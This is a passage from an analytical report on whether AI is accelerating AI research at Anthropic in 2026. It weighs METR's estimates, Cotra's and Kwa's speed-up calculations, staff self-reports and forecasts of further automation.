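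### Other explanations for the change

The published trend rests on one company's models over about a year, so other explanations are possible, including a one-time jump from a single large model. In early 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a family of models larger than its previous Opus models. A larger model can raise the scores once without making later research faster. dprkay redrew METR's graph to test this and found that a jump alone does not fit the later scores. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits quite well, so the lasting acceleration may be somewhat smaller than 1.9 times.

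A new training method could also have sped up progress. Epoch AI, the research group that created the original index, found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated compared with a straight line fitted to data from 2023 onward. The best fit used separate lines for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Human researchers developed the method for training reasoning models, so progress can speed up sharply without AI doing the research.

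Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about halfway through METR's baseline period. Suppose its models' scores rose by 10 points a year before that release and 20 points a year after it. The baseline average would be about 15 points a year. The recent rate of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times that average, but only 1.45 times the rate just before October 2025. METR lists an unusually slow baseline among the reasons the true acceleration could be smaller.

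The timing also fits poorly with the view that AI caused the whole change. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, cites Anthropic's figures for how much code each contributor adds. Compared with the average for 2021 to 2024, the amount was 2.5 times as high in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If AI's help with coding drove the acceleration, progress should have kept speeding up through the year, but an average rate for the year can't show whether it did. A one-time shift to a faster, steady pace would be valuable to Anthropic, but it would not be self-sustaining acceleration.

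Measuring the best models has also become harder. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's time-horizon test, so METR couldn't set a firm upper limit on the model's ability. The apparent acceleration in early 2026 might therefore have been a statistical artifact. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from METR's own tests of public models that abilities useful for AI research are growing quickly but getting harder to measure. Anthropic's benchmarks have the same problem, which can hide progress as well as exaggerate it.

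### From faster progress to faster researchers

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. She derives a speed-up of roughly tenfold in three steps.

The first step separates algorithms from training compute. Both make models better, but training compute has not grown faster than before, so better algorithms must account for all the extra speed. To double the overall rate of progress, algorithms must now improve three times as fast if the two used to contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms used to contribute two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three times, partly because nobody knows exactly how large the acceleration is or how much of it comes from AI.

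Next, Cotra separates researchers' labour from the computing power they need for experiments, and assumes that the two matter equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Research output is then proportional to the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of algorithmic progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.

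With an elasticity of 0.83, the range is about 4.5 to 12 instead of 4 to 9. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double the pace of algorithmic progress. So if AI labour has made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast, researchers and computing power cannot be such close complements. That would be important evidence about whether scarce computing power will hold back an intelligence explosion, but Cotra's argument can't provide that evidence because it assumes an answer to the question. AI might also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which this model leaves out. Researchers would then need a smaller speed-up to produce the same progress.

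The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows at about the old rate, so AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, the speed-up needed has risen from between fourfold and ninefold to perhaps tenfold, but says that much higher or lower figures are plausible.

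Cotra uses a tenfold speed-up to mean that each researcher achieves in one day what used to take ten. Giving each researcher nine assistants would achieve less, because they would duplicate some of the work. Anthropic probably couldn't have achieved this speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The table repeats the first two steps for other rates of progress that METR considers possible. It assumes that algorithms and training compute previously contributed equally, that AI is responsible for 80 percent of the extra speed, and that labour and experiment compute matter equally.

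| Overall progress compared with before | Algorithmic progress with AI's help | Researcher speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.4 times | 6 times |
| 3 times | 4.2 times | 18 times |

Squaring makes the result very sensitive to the starting figure. Using METR's 1.4 instead of 1.9 reduces the speed-up from 6 to 2.7, and Cotra's third step would raise both speed-ups by an uncertain amount. A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible, but it is inferred from several assumptions and has not been measured.

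### What AI does and what people still decide

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on November 30, 2026, describes how AI agents and people currently divide research work. AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test ideas. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

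METR's findings at Anthropic are similar. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. METR was therefore still measuring human-directed development, comparing people who had a great deal of help from AI with people who had less. This comparison doesn't show how fast AI systems would progress if they chose the goals and ideas themselves.

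Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its work changed during 2026. In April, its documentation for Mythos Preview put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's overall progress and described it as concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. In August, its public risk report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

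METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when capabilities progress, or can soon be expected to progress, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause.

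In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious, calling it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July but agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

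OpenAI has reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement and a 100-fold rise in the share of research computing used to run its coding models. These reports don't show how much faster OpenAI's research has become.

Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how well AI does research. Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks use well-defined, self-contained tasks that are easy to check, and choosing a research direction is rarely like that. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Scores could therefore rise twice as fast while AI's research judgement improved much more slowly, which would fit Anthropic's April account of gains concentrated in engineering.

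### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* gives an eightfold increase in code per contributor. Research output has not risen as much, since researchers also plan, read, interpret results and talk to colleagues. Kwa estimates the increase in research by assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI has not sped up the other half. In the simplest model, total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

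Kwa's estimate of total output depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it mostly can't (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers whose coding gets faster will move their time to other tasks. Kwa calculates that they would spend only 17 percent of their time on coding, so they would have to code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. They would then produce 2.75 times as much in total. If extra code is a better substitute (an elasticity of 2), they would spend 83 percent of their time on coding, need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and produce 2.9 times as much in total.

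The bigger uncertainty is whether a line of code is as useful as it used to be. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). If the same is true at Anthropic, contributors produce only 4.4 times as much useful code. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and both corrections together lower the estimate to about two times. Researchers also add many lines but make little progress when they ask AI for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves, such as a chart of how a project's tasks depend on each other.

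Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some colleagues at METR disagree with its assumptions. The figure could be too low because it leaves out AI's help with tasks other than coding. If AI made those tasks 1.3 times as fast, the simplest model would give 3.2 instead of 2.8.

This is well below Cotra's tenfold speed-up. If we work backwards through Cotra's first two steps, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and raise overall progress by only about a third. Several things could explain the gap. Kwa's data end in June, and Anthropic's models have improved since then. AI may be helping a great deal with work other than code. The acceleration may also be closer to METR's figure of 1.4, or AI may have contributed less to it than METR thinks.

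### How far to trust self-reports

Cotra notes that the tenfold estimate is close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. Such reports deserve some scepticism because of a trial METR ran between February and June 2025. METR had 16 experienced open-source developers do 246 tasks from their own projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent (METR, 2026).

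The result is mainly of historical interest because AI coding tools are much better now. But it still shows that skilled people can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These developers probably gain the most from it, so the trial is likely to underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so it was unclear how much time they had spent on any one task. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but they consider their data very weak evidence of how much more.

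Surveys avoid these problems but depend on people's impressions. Anthropic cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe through automated research. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the risk, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

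In a later survey, in March 2026, the median estimate was that AI made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to publish the exact question and how long people spent answering it. The wording could make a large difference. Someone who writes four times as much code with AI might truthfully answer "four" without making research four times as fast. So might someone who finishes a task in a quarter of the time but would not have done it without AI.

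The table compares the main estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers.

| Source | Date | Speed-up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey | March 2026 | 4 times | Staff judge their own output |
| Kwa | July 2026 | 2.5 times | Amount of code |
| Cotra | November 2026 | About 10 times | METR's estimate of overall progress |
| Informal staff reports | Cited in November 2026 | About 12 times | Staff judge their own output |

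The self-reported figure may have risen from 4 to 12 because staff were using stronger models by the autumn. But the two figures are answers to different questions, and the second does not come from a formal survey. The lowest estimate is the only one based on counting something the researchers produced.

### What forecasters expect

Several forecasters underestimated how quickly AI research would speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. In July, Kwa thought AI might double the pace of research at Anthropic "in the next year or so". Four months later, METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up.

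Some sceptical claims also became outdated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) argued in November 2025 that AI progress had followed a smooth trend with no sign of acceleration, and that people had devised every major advance. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic had begun to speed up in October. The second claim has held up better, because people still choose which ideas to pursue, although AI systems now propose some of them.

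Expected timelines have since become much shorter. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, an earlier pilot study, suggested that AI agents might match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade if trends continued. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's newer extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

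These dates depend mostly on whether the pace keeps rising. The next two years will bring about four years' worth of earlier progress if Anthropic stays at twice its earlier rate, and 12 years' worth if the pace doubles again each year. A single year of doubled progress is consistent with both paths. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of the bottlenecks is among the material Anthropic redacted.
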